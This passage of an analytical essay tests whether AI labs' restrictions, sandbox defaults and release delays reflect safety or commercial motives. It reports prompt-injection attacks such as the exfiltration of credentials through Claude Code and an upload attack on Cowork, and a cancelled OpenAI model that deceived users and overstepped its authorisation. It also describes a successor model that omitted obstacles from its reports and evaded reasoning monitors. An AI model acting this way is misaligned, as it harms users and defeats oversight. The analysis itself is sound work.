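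Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives a second safety reason. If another frontier laboratory relied on Claude for its research, and a hidden flaw led Claude to undermine that research, Anthropic would have little chance of noticing. Making Fable less useful for such work gives other laboratories less reason to use it. The argument is odd but coherent, and a company interested only in market share would probably not have thought of it.

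Most of the anger was about the secrecy. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Ready, 2026) described training small models to rank results for a travel app. If Claude gave bad advice on such a project, the developer could not know whether Claude had made a mistake, the problem was unsolvable or Anthropic had intervened. Academic researchers also worried that they might unknowingly be testing a weakened model. Lambert wondered why AI research requests were not handed off openly, like those on other sensitive subjects. The inconsistency made him think the measure had more to do with Anthropic's competitive position than with safety.

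Other critics objected to the limit itself. *Behold Mythos!*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, compared it to Microsoft forbidding developers to use Windows to build programs that compete with Microsoft's. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes Behnam Neyshabur, who had helped lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist and thought that concentrating such abilities in one company would slow science. The Next Web (2026) described the limit as an attempt to keep Chinese laboratories out, and noted that the loudest complaints came from Anthropic's own side.

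Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic's policy didn't follow from its stated aim of slowing AI down. Howard, who does not want to slow AI down himself, argued that a company with that aim and the best model should stop using the model for its own research and let everyone else use it. Others might then catch up, but nobody would move the frontier forward, and Anthropic had done the reverse of what he described.

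Anthropic backed down the day after the launch. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson said, and the company apologised. It kept the limit but began openly handing flagged requests to Opus 4.8, as it did for biology and cybersecurity. In the API, where requests are not handed off automatically by default, customers get a refusal with a reason. Lambert praised the quick change but said it did not fully restore trust.

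In a post that Willison (2026) quotes, Anthropic explained why it originally hid the limit. It said that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it, and that this takes time to get right. A hidden safeguard can be narrower, so Anthropic could launch sooner with fewer false alarms. This is plausible, but it only explains why Anthropic hid the limit, not why it wanted one. Looking at whom the limit covered helps with that second question.

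Anthropic's own researchers could still use the model for AI research, and the system card gives examples of this. A company that feared AI progress in general should have restricted itself too. The Council on Foreign Relations quotes an Anthropic report as saying that an effective slowdown "would likely be a good thing", so Howard's objection has some merit. Anthropic could reply that it feared only developers with poor safeguards, and that nobody gains if the careful ones stop.

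But a company with that fear should also be willing to help careful competitors. Anthropic was planning vetted access for cybersecurity organisations and biologists who needed the abilities it had blocked. Its launch announcement offered nothing similar to AI developers who could show that their safeguards were good. Perhaps Anthropic had no reliable way to check, although it could have said what evidence it would accept. One would expect a company with a commercial motive to limit every competitor, however careful.

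The limit was also cheap. The Information had put Anthropic's annualized sales at $19 billion in March. If the affected traffic brought in an average share of sales, and Anthropic lost all of it, the loss would be

$19 billion × 0.0003 = $5.7 million a year

Flagged users still got answers, so the true loss was probably smaller. The figure would still be small even if sales had tripled by June. Anthropic presumably did not expect the public anger, which may have cost it more. The limit is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic was concerned about safety.

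The safety benefit may have been modest too. Anthropic judged that the underlying model was not close to replacing its research staff, and it had not seen AI produce a sustained doubling of its research speed. A smaller speedup could still matter in a close race. Anthropic probably had more than one sufficient reason for the limit, but the way it drew the limit suggests a reluctance to help any competitor more than a fear of helping careless ones.

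### When belief and profit coincide

Thompson traces Anthropic's profitable safety policies to a sincere belief that it alone takes the dangers of superintelligence seriously enough.

Thompson argues that if distillation makes models interchangeable, the profits will go to whoever owns the product people use, because users find it hard to leave. In his view, Anthropic therefore needs to sell finished products as well as access to a model, and it needs data on real use to improve them. When it launched Fable, Anthropic began keeping data from all use of Fable, Mythos 5 and later models of similar ability for 30 days, even for business customers whose data it had promised not to keep. It said it needed the data to detect attacks and would not train models on it, but Thompson suspects that it eventually will.

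The belief is also useful in hiring. Anthropic can offer researchers the chance to build something extremely powerful while seeing themselves as the people careful enough to do it. Ten years earlier, Sutskever had expected openness to help OpenAI recruit.

This account can fit almost any evidence. A safety policy that makes money confirms it, and the account also allows for companies that seem sincere. Cases in which safety and profit conflict are a better test. Thompson's essay mentions one, Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic insisted on tighter controls over surveillance and autonomous weapons. A company that cared only about revenue would have had good reason to give in to such a large customer.

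Outsiders can also check Thompson's prediction that Anthropic would start restricting its API in the name of safety and offer its models' abilities through products designed for particular kinds of work. By late 2026 Anthropic had not done so with Fable. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced that the new Fable was available to all users in November for $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, 20% less than the first version cost in June. Prices fall for many reasons, but a company preparing to withdraw its best model from the API would probably not try to attract more customers to it.

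### Keeping the best model in-house

The writer Alex Kantrowitz argues in Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* that a developer's best commercial strategy depends on how far ahead it is. A company with a long lead can sell access to its model at a high price. When several companies are level, access becomes cheap, and companies make their money from products built on the models. A company with a narrow lead might do best to keep its newest model to itself and use it to build software that competitors cannot match with older models.

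This would be a restriction with no safety motive at all, though a company could easily describe it as one. It would also be expensive, as Kantrowitz acknowledges. Take a developer that earns $4 billion a year in profit from its API and $5 billion from its own products (the figures are invented). Suppose it would lose three quarters of its API profit if it offered only its second-best model. To break even, exclusive use of the best model would have to raise the profit on its products by

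(0.75 × $4 billion) ÷ $5 billion = 60%

API customers who leave may not return after rivals have caught up, so the company could lose their business for longer than it keeps its advantage. A company preparing to sell shares would find such a loss especially hard to explain.

A developer that is short of chips gives up less when it stops selling its best model through the API, because it can use the freed chips to run its own products. It could also truthfully say that it lacked the capacity to offer the model to everyone. An outsider would have to see how the company divided its chips between its products and its API to know whether it was acting from lack of capacity or for commercial advantage.

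Kantrowitz reports that Altman rejected the idea in an interview. "I want to put that in everyone's hands," Altman said of OpenAI's best models, and he called the concentration of power over AI terrifying. This promise is easy to make while OpenAI depends on API customers and wants investors, but breaking it would embarrass Altman because he made it in public. It would be more credible if he had said how soon after training a model OpenAI would offer it to customers.

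The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic has disclosed an internal model, Model 2, that it does not plan to release. Developers train many models as experiments or as steps towards later ones, so an unreleased model alone is not evidence of hoarding. It would become evidence if Anthropic used Model 2 to build products that competed with its customers while selling them a weaker model. The public record so far suggests that Anthropic is not hoarding. It first withheld Mythos from the public, but within about two months it was selling access to a model of the same class, with safeguards, to anyone who would pay.

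### Danger warnings as marketing

A developer that says its model is too dangerous to release freely is also telling customers and investors that the model is very good. Altman, who runs Anthropic's main competitor, has compared its warnings to announcing a bomb and then selling people the shelter. After the Fable launch, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that the hidden limit had greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety was "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs", as Goldman reports.

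The accusation combines two claims, that the danger is exaggerated and that the company talks about it in order to sell. Outsiders can test the first. According to Willison, the UK's AI Security Institute independently evaluated an early version of Mythos and supported Anthropic's claim that it was exceptionally good at finding security flaws. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 271 vulnerabilities that the model identified in its first evaluation of the code. Mozilla fixed about 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025 and 423 in April 2026. It was working with Anthropic, and it credited its own improved methods as well as better models, but the fixes show that the bugs were real.

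These results make it hard to argue that Anthropic invented the danger. They are much weaker evidence about its motive, because a true warning works even better as advertising than a false one. Evidence of why a company issues warnings has to come from details that a marketing department would have left out.

The system card contains several statements that would make poor advertising. Anthropic placed Mythos 5 in the lower of its two risk tiers for cyberattacks, even though it chose to add safeguards, and it rated the risk from the model's own misbehaviour as very low. Such ratings would not help to sell a product as frightening. Anthropic also reported that the model had become worse in some respects at handling conversations about suicide and self-harm, which would frighten customers without impressing them. However, few customers read a document of more than 300 pages, so a company can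 put its caveats there while the press repeats the warning.

The marketing explanation would be stronger if a company's warnings came only with product launches, included no test results, and stopped when a competitor released something similar. It would be stronger still if the company kept selling an older model with the same dangerous abilities and no safeguards. It would be weaker if a company warned about a model that was dangerous but otherwise unimpressive, or turned away customers it had the chips to serve. Warnings are also harder to explain as marketing when the company has nothing to sell. This is one reason OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 in 2019 still matters to the dispute, although OpenAI needed investors even then.

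## Checking the defaults that confine AI agents

A strict sandbox default may not be good evidence of concern for safety, because developers can have commercial reasons both to loosen a sandbox and to keep it strict. An agent that can reach few files and keeps stopping to ask permission gets less work done. But a sandbox can also make an agent more convenient, because an agent that can't do much damage doesn't have to ask its user about every step.

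### What a coding agent may do

OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code both run commands on the user's own computer. Without limits, they could do anything the user can do there, such as delete files or send them to a stranger. Developers limit them with a sandbox, which is a boundary that the operating system enforces, and an approval policy, which determines when the agent has to stop and ask. According to OpenAI's documentation page *Sandbox*, Codex can work without interruption inside the boundary and asks only when it needs to cross it.

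Codex can read files almost anywhere on the computer, but its other defaults are stricter. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* gives these settings, as of mid-2026:

| Action | Default | How the user can widen it |
|---|---|---|
| Changing files | Only in the project folder and temporary folders | Approve one edit elsewhere, or add folders in the settings |
| Using the internet | Off | Approve one command, or turn on network access for all sites or a chosen list |
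| Searching the web | Only OpenAI's stored copies of pages | Switch to live results |
| Running commands | No approval needed within these limits | Choose full access, which removes both the limits and the prompts |

When a programmer asks Codex to fix a bug, Codex can read the code, edit it and run the project's tests without asking permission. It has to ask before downloading a software package, because that uses the internet. Even inside the project folder, it can't change the subfolders that hold the project's version history and Codex's own settings. This makes it harder for Codex to destroy earlier versions of the code or loosen its own limits.

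Claude Code has a similar sandbox, but it is off until the user turns it on, according to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*. Once it is on, commands can change files only in the working folder and a few other places, and the list of websites they may contact starts empty. They can still read most files on the computer, including those that store passwords and keys, unless the user blocks those separately. The sandbox covers only shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), not Claude's built-in tools for editing files and fetching web pages. In September 2026 GitHub (2026) added a sandbox to its Copilot app, also off by default.

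### Prompt injection

The threat developers cite most often is prompt injection, hostile text that an agent reads and obeys. An agent takes in web pages, files and messages as text, and its model can't reliably distinguish information from instructions. For example, an attacker might hide an instruction in a project's introductory file to send the user's passwords to a website.

The attack succeeds only if the agent reads the text, follows it, finds the passwords and sends them out. A sandbox with no internet access blocks the last step even if the agent has followed the text. Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* describes how much effort OpenAI put into blocking network access. Its first Windows version relied on network settings that a program could ignore. OpenAI replaced it with one that uses the Windows firewall, even though users then needed administrator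 rights to set it up. OpenAI would probably have kept the first version if it had cared only about convenience.

Anthropic tested a related attack in February 2026. A researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prompt into Claude Code that looked like routine work but included an instruction to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that a filter that detects departures from the user's wishes would not have caught the attack, because the instruction came from the user. Only limits on file and network access would have stopped it.

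A list of approved websites can fail as well. The list for Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, has to include Anthropic's servers. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could get Claude to upload a user's documents to the attacker's Anthropic account. Anthropic now blocks requests that carry another account's key.

How much a default helps against prompt injection depends on the model. Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic hired, ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each against several models. With Codex's automated reviewer on, 5.83% of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded, compared with 19.03% when Sol had full access. No attacks succeeded against three Claude models running with Anthropic's equivalent, and only 0.09% succeeded against Claude models without it, so most of the protection came from the models themselves. Anthropic published these results in a post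 promoting its product. The test also left out the safeguards in each company's browser extension, and OpenAI has since updated its reviewer.

Many of the accidents Anthropic has recorded involved no attacker. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists cases from the company's internal log. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a shared code repository. Another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. Anthropic attributes these cases to overeagerness, meaning that the model tried to help but went further than the user intended. A sandbox can limit this kind of damage too, so a developer would have a safety reason to use one even if nobody attacked its agents.

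### How often users simply approve

Before Anthropic introduced its sandbox, Claude Code asked users about every file change, command and network connection, and they approved about 93% of the requests. Anthropic found that the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%. By August 2026 the approval rate was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. If 99 of 100 requests are harmless, a perfectly attentive user will approve 99% of them. OpenAI's automated reviewer approves roughly the same share. Anthropic's users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented to them, so they read at least some of what they are shown.

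In a controlled experiment, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do programming work and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands. The rate was about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

The testers stopped only six commands that the classifier let through. Using both would therefore have caught

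(937 + 6) ÷ 1,053 = 89.6%

of the commands, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. The human check added almost nothing. But the testers were working on someone else's code in a test environment, and a programmer whose own database was at risk might have paid more attention. CodeReport Global's *AI Coding Agent Permissions* (2026) cites a survey of 203 users that points the same way as Anthropic's experiment. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved some of its actions without looking closely.

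Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for occurred in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of sessions that used the classifier. Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged all of these sessions, so the figures don't show how often harm occurs in ordinary use. People may also choose manual approval for their riskiest work.

Permission prompts can make users less safe by driving them to turn off the protections. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) found that a sizable minority of internal users at OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with "python", which permits almost anything because Python is a general programming language.

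OpenAI responded by sending approval requests to a second AI agent instead of the user. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted a user under manual approval. The reviewing agent approved 713 and rejected seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four of those seven, so it stopped to ask the user only three times.

### Sorting the motives

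When Claude runs code in Anthropic's chat app, it does so in a sandbox, a temporary container on Anthropic's servers. Anthropic says that this container protects its own infrastructure and keeps customers' data apart, and users can't switch it off. But programmers who run Codex or Claude Code on their own computers can remove nearly every limit. The difference suggests self-interest, because Anthropic keeps firm control where its own servers and other customers are at risk.

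Cowork doesn't fit that pattern. It runs on the user's computer, but Anthropic confined the code it runs to a virtual machine, a simulated computer that can access only the folders the user shares. Anthropic did not expect office workers to judge whether a command was dangerous, so it wanted a boundary that was always on. Concern for the user explains this choice better than protection of Anthropic's servers.

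Both companies also restrict their own staff. OpenAI's published internal settings for Codex (OpenAI, 2026) rule out full access, and employees can't override them. Anthropic uses its classifier by default for all internal work with Claude Code. These rules are good evidence that the companies consider the danger real, though they don't show concern for the public, because they protect the companies' own code.

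OpenAI and Anthropic have worked to remove approval prompts. If they used the prompts mainly to shift liability to users, they would keep them even if nobody read them, because every click records the user's consent. Warnings in the names of settings give the companies some of the same legal protection without interrupting users. Codex users who want no limits have to choose "danger-full-access", and the Claude Code equivalent is "dangerously-skip-permissions".

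The main commercial motive for making the classifier the default is convenience. Anthropic reports that business customers who use it complete about 25% more code changes, although the busiest programmers may have been the first to adopt it. A shortage of computing power would be a reason against the change, because an agent that doesn't stop to ask uses more inference. Anthropic made the classifier the default in the same month it warned subscribers about tight capacity, so it probably didn't do this to save compute.

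Safety and convenience both seem to have been deciding motives for the current defaults. If developers had not been concerned about safety, they could have given agents full access from the start, as many users wanted. They could also have kept asking users to approve every command if there had been no demand for convenience.

### How the defaults changed

In 2023, ChatGPT's Code Interpreter ran programs on OpenAI's servers with no internet access, so it could not access the user's computer. Claude Code, which launched in 2025, worked directly on the programmer's machine and needed different restrictions. It could read files freely but had to ask before changing a file, running a command or using the network. Within weeks, Anthropic noticed that users were paying less attention to the permission prompts, and it then built the sandbox.

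OpenAI loosened Codex's default permissions in a similar way. The early presets ranged from "suggest", which allowed no changes without approval, to "full-auto" (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI Approval Modes and Sandbox Security Model*). The default in mid-2026 matched the old middle preset, "auto-edit", which let Codex change project files and run commands inside a sandbox. On Windows, users had to approve nearly every command or give Codex full access until OpenAI built a sandbox.

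Anthropic introduced its classifier in March 2026 as an option called auto mode. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* called the existing defaults "purposefully conservative" but acknowledged that they kept users from leaving a large task to run. The classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone too far. Anthropic wrote that switching to auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who approved every action carefully.

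Auto mode became the default on most paid plans on 14 August. Before that, Anthropic had given the classifier more information about the project it was protecting and had hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to attack it. The improvements reduced the classifier's miss rate on Apollo's attacks from 12% to 7%. By December auto mode was the default for terminal sessions and the code editor VS Code on all plans, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

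This loosening came with a new technical protection, but not the strongest one available. In May, Anthropic described the classifier as one layer of defence inside a sandbox, "not a substitute for one". But the sandbox was still off by default in December, so a user who keeps the default settings relies on a classifier that sometimes errs, with no sandbox to confine the agent when it does. The most likely reason Anthropic left it off is that customers dislike how a sandbox can stop legitimate commands from working.

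OpenAI made a smaller change on 20 August, when it retired an optional Codex setting called "untrusted". *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (Vaughan, 2026) says the setting made Codex ask about every command that would change something, even when the sandbox already confined it. Cautious users lost this second check but kept the sandbox. In November, OpenAI engineer Bolin (2026) still described the sandbox in *Inside the Codex sandbox* as running commands "with limits you control".

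### Accident and misuse

A default that the user can switch off protects against accidents more than against misuse. It can prevent a distracted programmer's agent from deleting the wrong files. It also helps against prompt injection, because the attacker doesn't control the settings. But someone who wants to use an agent to break into other people's computers can choose full access. Protection against that has to come from other measures, such as the model's refusals and the developer's monitoring of its customers.

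These defaults also offer little protection against a model that deliberately hides what it is doing. Trębacz and colleagues warn that such a model could make a harmful request look innocent, or do harm inside the sandbox, where the reviewing agent never checks. Isolation can also fail outright, as it did during OpenAI's evaluations in July 2026.

OpenAI and Anthropic both let an organisation's administrators fix settings that individual users can't change. If a bank stops its programmers from turning off Codex's sandbox, it can rely on the sandbox more, but that protection comes from the bank's decision as much as from OpenAI's default.

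## Checking whether safety findings decided the matter

If a developer restricts a model for safety reasons, it should have found or feared a specific risk beforehand, and the restriction should end when that assessment changes. Few cases are that clear, partly because developers continually improve their safeguards and can cite some progress whenever they decide to widen access.

### GPT-2 in four stages

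In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write several coherent paragraphs, and published only the smallest of its four versions. OpenAI feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others by email and automate abuse on social media. It published the rest over nine months. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI's own review of the release, give the stages:

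| Month in 2019 | Size (number of weights) | What OpenAI published after the first stage |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four versions, to help people build detectors |
| August | 774 million | The first edition of the review |
| November | 1.5 billion | An updated review and the code for a detector |

In February, OpenAI had let only a few news outlets try the model it was withholding, and it had no evidence of misuse. It acted on a forecast and admitted it was unsure how to describe the risk. It then monitored websites and forums known for disinformation and hate campaigns, and gave four research institutions access to the larger versions or their outputs.

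Some of the findings were worrying. Researchers at Cornell University showed people the most readable fake news stories that GPT-2 produced. People found about 66% of the stories from the 355-million-parameter version credible, and about 75% of those from the two largest versions, similar to the figure for real New York Times articles. A team at the Middlebury Institute retrained GPT-2 on extremist writings and found that its output quickly came to reflect each ideology.

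OpenAI found little sign that anyone was misusing these abilities. People on the forums discussed misusing GPT-2, but they showed little technical understanding, and the talk had declined by mid-May. OpenAI thought press coverage of its announcement had prompted the talk. It acknowledged that it would probably not have noticed a skilled group such as a state intelligence agency.

Meanwhile, a student at the Technical University of Munich replicated GPT-2 but decided not to publish the result after discussing it with researchers. In August, two Brown University researchers published a similar model, built with about $50,000 of cloud computing, partly to prove it could be done. OpenAI's staff conceded that withholding the full model could no longer stop a determined person.

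By November OpenAI therefore had at least two sufficient reasons to publish: it had seen minimal misuse, and outsiders could build the model anyway. Withholding the largest version also offered less protection, since the Cornell researchers' follow-up study found a smaller difference between the two largest versions than between the 355-million and 774-million ones.

Many academics had thought from the beginning that OpenAI was exaggerating. *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports that some suspected a publicity stunt, because OpenAI had let selected news outlets try a model that it was withholding from researchers. An open letter in the online AI magazine The Gradient urged OpenAI to publish the model. The letter compared the model to Photoshop, which had done limited damage because everyone knew that photographs could be faked.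 OpenAI partly agreed, since one purpose of its delay was to give the public time to become more sceptical of what it read.

Fear of misuse was probably the deciding motive for delaying the full release of GPT-2. The publicity was also useful to OpenAI, which set up a for-profit arm in March 2019 and received a $1 billion investment from Microsoft that July. But if OpenAI had only wanted to make money from GPT-2, it would probably have kept the largest version and sold access to it, as it did with GPT-3 a year later. Instead it gave the largest version away after Microsoft had invested. A shortage of chips can't explain the delay, because people who download a model run it on their own machines.

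### What a harmless outcome shows

OpenAI later played down the danger in a 2025 post about its approach to safety. It described its treatment of GPT-2 as "outsized caution" and attributed that caution to a belief that human-level AI would arrive in a sudden leap. Miles Brundage, who had helped plan the release and had since left the company, replied that none of the caution rested on that belief. He said the staged release had been an early example of the gradual approach OpenAI now recommended. Nolan reports that Brundage was more worried about the future, because he thought the post implied that a company needs overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before it holds anything back.

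The fact that GPT-2 did little visible harm says less about the original decision than OpenAI's post implies. Suppose that in February 2019 OpenAI had put the chance of serious misuse at 5%, while a critic put it at zero (all the numbers here are invented). OpenAI would then have expected a harmless outcome with a probability of 95%, and the critic with a probability of 100%. The harmless outcome favours the critic by only

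1 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 1.05

to 1, which should hardly change anyone's mind.

The delay was sensible if the expected harm it could have prevented was greater than the harm it did to research. If serious misuse had a 1 in 20 chance of happening and would have done 100 units of damage, the expected damage was 5 units. A delay that prevented all of that damage and did 2 units of harm to research would have been worthwhile, although it would have looked unnecessary 19 times out of 20. If it could have prevented only a third of the damage, the benefit would have been about 1.7 units, and OpenAI should have published at once. Critics who thought that others would soon replicate GPT-2 were in effect arguing that a delay would prevent too little damage to be worthwhile, which could be true even if the model was dangerous.

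A harmless outcome counts for more against a confident warning. Someone who had put the chance of serious misuse at 80% would have expected a harmless outcome only one time in five. A long series of harmless outcomes also adds up. If a developer gave 20 models a 5% chance each of causing serious harm, and the risks were independent, the probability that none would do so is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

so it would be too early to call the developer an alarmist. If it had said 20% each time, the probability would be about 1%, and people would have good reason to stop believing its warnings.

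The outcome is also only partial evidence of what immediate publication would have done, because researchers had nine months to study the smaller versions and build detectors before the full model came out. It doesn't show OpenAI's motive either, because GPT-2 would have turned out equally harmless whether the company was sincerely worried or wanted headlines.

### The end of two waitlists

OpenAI put customers on a waitlist when it launched GPT-3 in June 2020, and dropped the waitlist on 18 November 2021. In its announcement, OpenAI attributed the change to progress on safety. It mentioned new versions of the model that followed instructions better, a way of getting more truthful answers, and a free filter for developers to catch harmful text.

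At least some of the progress was real. In a January 2022 paper on how it trained its instruction-following models, OpenAI reported that they produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful. But models that follow instructions are also better products, so OpenAI would have built them even if it had not been worried about misuse. OpenAI also had competition by then. In August 2021 the Israeli company AI21 Labs had opened Jurassic-1, which was about the same size as GPT-3, to anyone who signed up.

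Ending the waitlist let more people experiment with GPT-3, but OpenAI still reviewed applications before developers could launch them to the public. This fits a safety motive fairly well, because OpenAI dropped a crude control over who could use the model and kept a narrower one over what they did with it. It also fits a desire for more customers, and the three-month gap between the rival's launch and OpenAI's decision is too short to rule out either explanation.

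The timing is more suspicious for DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator. OpenAI announced it in April 2022 with a waitlist, which it dropped on 28 September. It said that experience with real users had helped it make its filters better at rejecting requests for sexual and violent images and develop new ways to detect misuse. By then, more than 1.5 million people were making over two million images a day. OpenAI did not publish how often its filters failed, so outsiders couldn't tell how much they had improved.

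The waitlist ended 37 days after Stability AI, a London company, publicly released the weights of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on 22 August. Stability AI had also intended to release its model in stages. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), a paper on ways of releasing AI models, reports that the company offered a hosted version first, but that the weights leaked 12 days later. Anyone with a suitable computer could now make images for free without following OpenAI's rules, so people had much less reason to wait for DALL-E 2.

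OpenAI may have ended the waitlist because it was losing users to Stable Diffusion, a free rival, and cited safety progress that it could have cited a month earlier or later. It may instead have been following a plan. In July, before Stable Diffusion came out, it had already begun inviting a million people from the waitlist and charging for heavier use. It also loosened a separate restriction on 19 September by letting users upload and edit pictures of real faces, again citing better safeguards.

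The July invitations suggest that OpenAI would eventually have opened DALL-E 2 to everyone even without competition, but competition probably determined when it ended the waitlist. Better filters may have been a condition for ending it at all. The rival's release also weakened the safety case for waiting, because anyone OpenAI kept out could make much the same image elsewhere. Although this would have been awkward for a company selling images to say, OpenAI could honestly have given it as the reason for ending the waitlist.

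### The delayed open-weight model

OpenAI gave two different reasons for delaying gpt-oss, the open-weight models it published in August 2025. Altman had promised an open-weight model that spring. On 10 June he said it would come later in the summer because the research team had done something unexpected and impressive that needed more time. On 11 July, a week before the new launch date, he delayed it again without saying for how long. This time he said OpenAI needed to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas, because it could not take the weights back after publishing them.

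The June explanation makes the July one more credible. If Altman routinely presented delays as safety measures, he would probably have done so in June too. The stated concern also makes sense for an open-weight release, which cannot be undone.

Competition could also explain the second delay. Moonshot released Kimi K2, a strong open-weight model, on the day Altman announced the delay, and OpenAI had reason to worry that its own model would look weak beside it. Aidan Clark, who led the open-weight work, said the team thought its model was excellent but wanted to be proud of it "along every axis", which could cover quality as well as safety.

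OpenAI published the weights on 5 August, 25 days after the second delay, with a paper on the tests. Its researchers had tried to create the most dangerous version of the larger model they could by training it further on biology and cybersecurity tasks. Even this version did not reach "High" capability under OpenAI's safety framework. The researchers also compared it with existing open models, including Kimi K2, and concluded that it might add slightly to what those models could do in biology.

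These tests address the danger Altman had described, so they are good evidence that safety was at least one sufficient reason for the delay. They would be better evidence if OpenAI had said in July which tests remained and what result would stop the release. OpenAI delayed because it had not finished checking, not because it had found a problem. The comparison with other models also shows how a rival's release can legitimately affect a safety decision, because a new model adds less danger when the models people can already download are more capable.

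### Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The Wall Street Journal had reported the cancellation earlier that day. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back. Jain said it had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One concerned the limits of what users had authorised and the other how the model reported its actions, according to Kanchwala (2026) in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*.

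The cancellation is strong evidence for a safety motive because OpenAI had a specific finding before it acted and gave up a valuable model it had already trained. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, notes that people expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help, which is what businesses want from an agent. Google announced a new flagship model two days later, when OpenAI had nothing to launch in response.

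The other motives explain the cancellation less well. A company short of chips would limit use of a better model or charge more for it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5. A company afraid of distillation could restrict the model to a few customers. The news was also poor advertising, because customers learned from it that OpenAI's newest agent was less trustworthy than the one they were already using.

OpenAI doesn't cancel every model in which it finds a danger. Less than four weeks earlier, after strengthening its protections, it had released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the model could, with the right tools and access, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. The difference between the two decisions makes sense because a developer can use classifiers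 to stop a customer from misusing a dangerous ability, but classifiers help less when the model misleads the customer who is supposed to supervise it.

There are two reasons not to make too much of the cancellation. First, an agent that exceeds its instructions and gives a false account of its work is a bad product as well as a dangerous one, so a company that cared only about satisfying customers or avoiding lawsuits might also have cancelled it. Second, the cancellation cost OpenAI less than it might seem. According to Davis (2026), a short summary of the Journal's report, OpenAI planned to use the same base model for further research. A base model is the result of the first and usually largest stage of training, before the developer trains the model to behave in a particular way. OpenAI therefore lost some later training and some weeks of sales, but kept much of what it had paid for.

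### Political pressure and the next Astra

Political pressure and staff departures gave OpenAI good reason to show that it could cancel a launch. The day after OpenAI confirmed the cancellation, AI companies signed voluntary safety commitments with President Trump. California's attorney general was investigating the attack on Hugging Face. Some of OpenAI's senior safety staff had left over the summer, including Johannes Heidecke, its previous head of safety systems. In August, Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would leave if OpenAI did not pause.

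However, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in the week before the cancellation, all under much the same pressure. GPT-6.1 Astra differed from these models in its test results, so pressure alone can't explain why OpenAI cancelled it. OpenAI had evidently dropped one model and not the whole series, because in October it published safety results for another model in the series, GPT-6.1 Terra. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests of whether Terra respects warnings and avoids deceiving users.

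Pressure may still have made OpenAI take the results more seriously. After the attack on Hugging Face, it paused some of its training for two weeks to improve isolation, monitoring and the training that shapes a model's behaviour. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* adds that the company kept some larger training runs for future versions of Astra on hold for longer, and restarted a large one on 28 August after introducing new safety and security requirements. It had therefore raised its standards a month before the cancellation, in response to an embarrassing incident. Without that incident, the same test results might not have been enough to stop the launch. If so, the findings and the pressure were both decisive.

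The release of GPT-6.2 Astra is a better test of OpenAI's standards. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out on 17 November, 50 days after the cancellation. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 in October, so customers waited about two and a half to seven weeks longer than planned for a new Astra. If safety findings had decided the matter, the new model should have done better on the two evaluations that its cancelled predecessor failed.

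OpenAI reported mixed results, according to the company summary reproduced in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the system card. The new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developer intends, especially those that involve working as an agent. But they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of noticing when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

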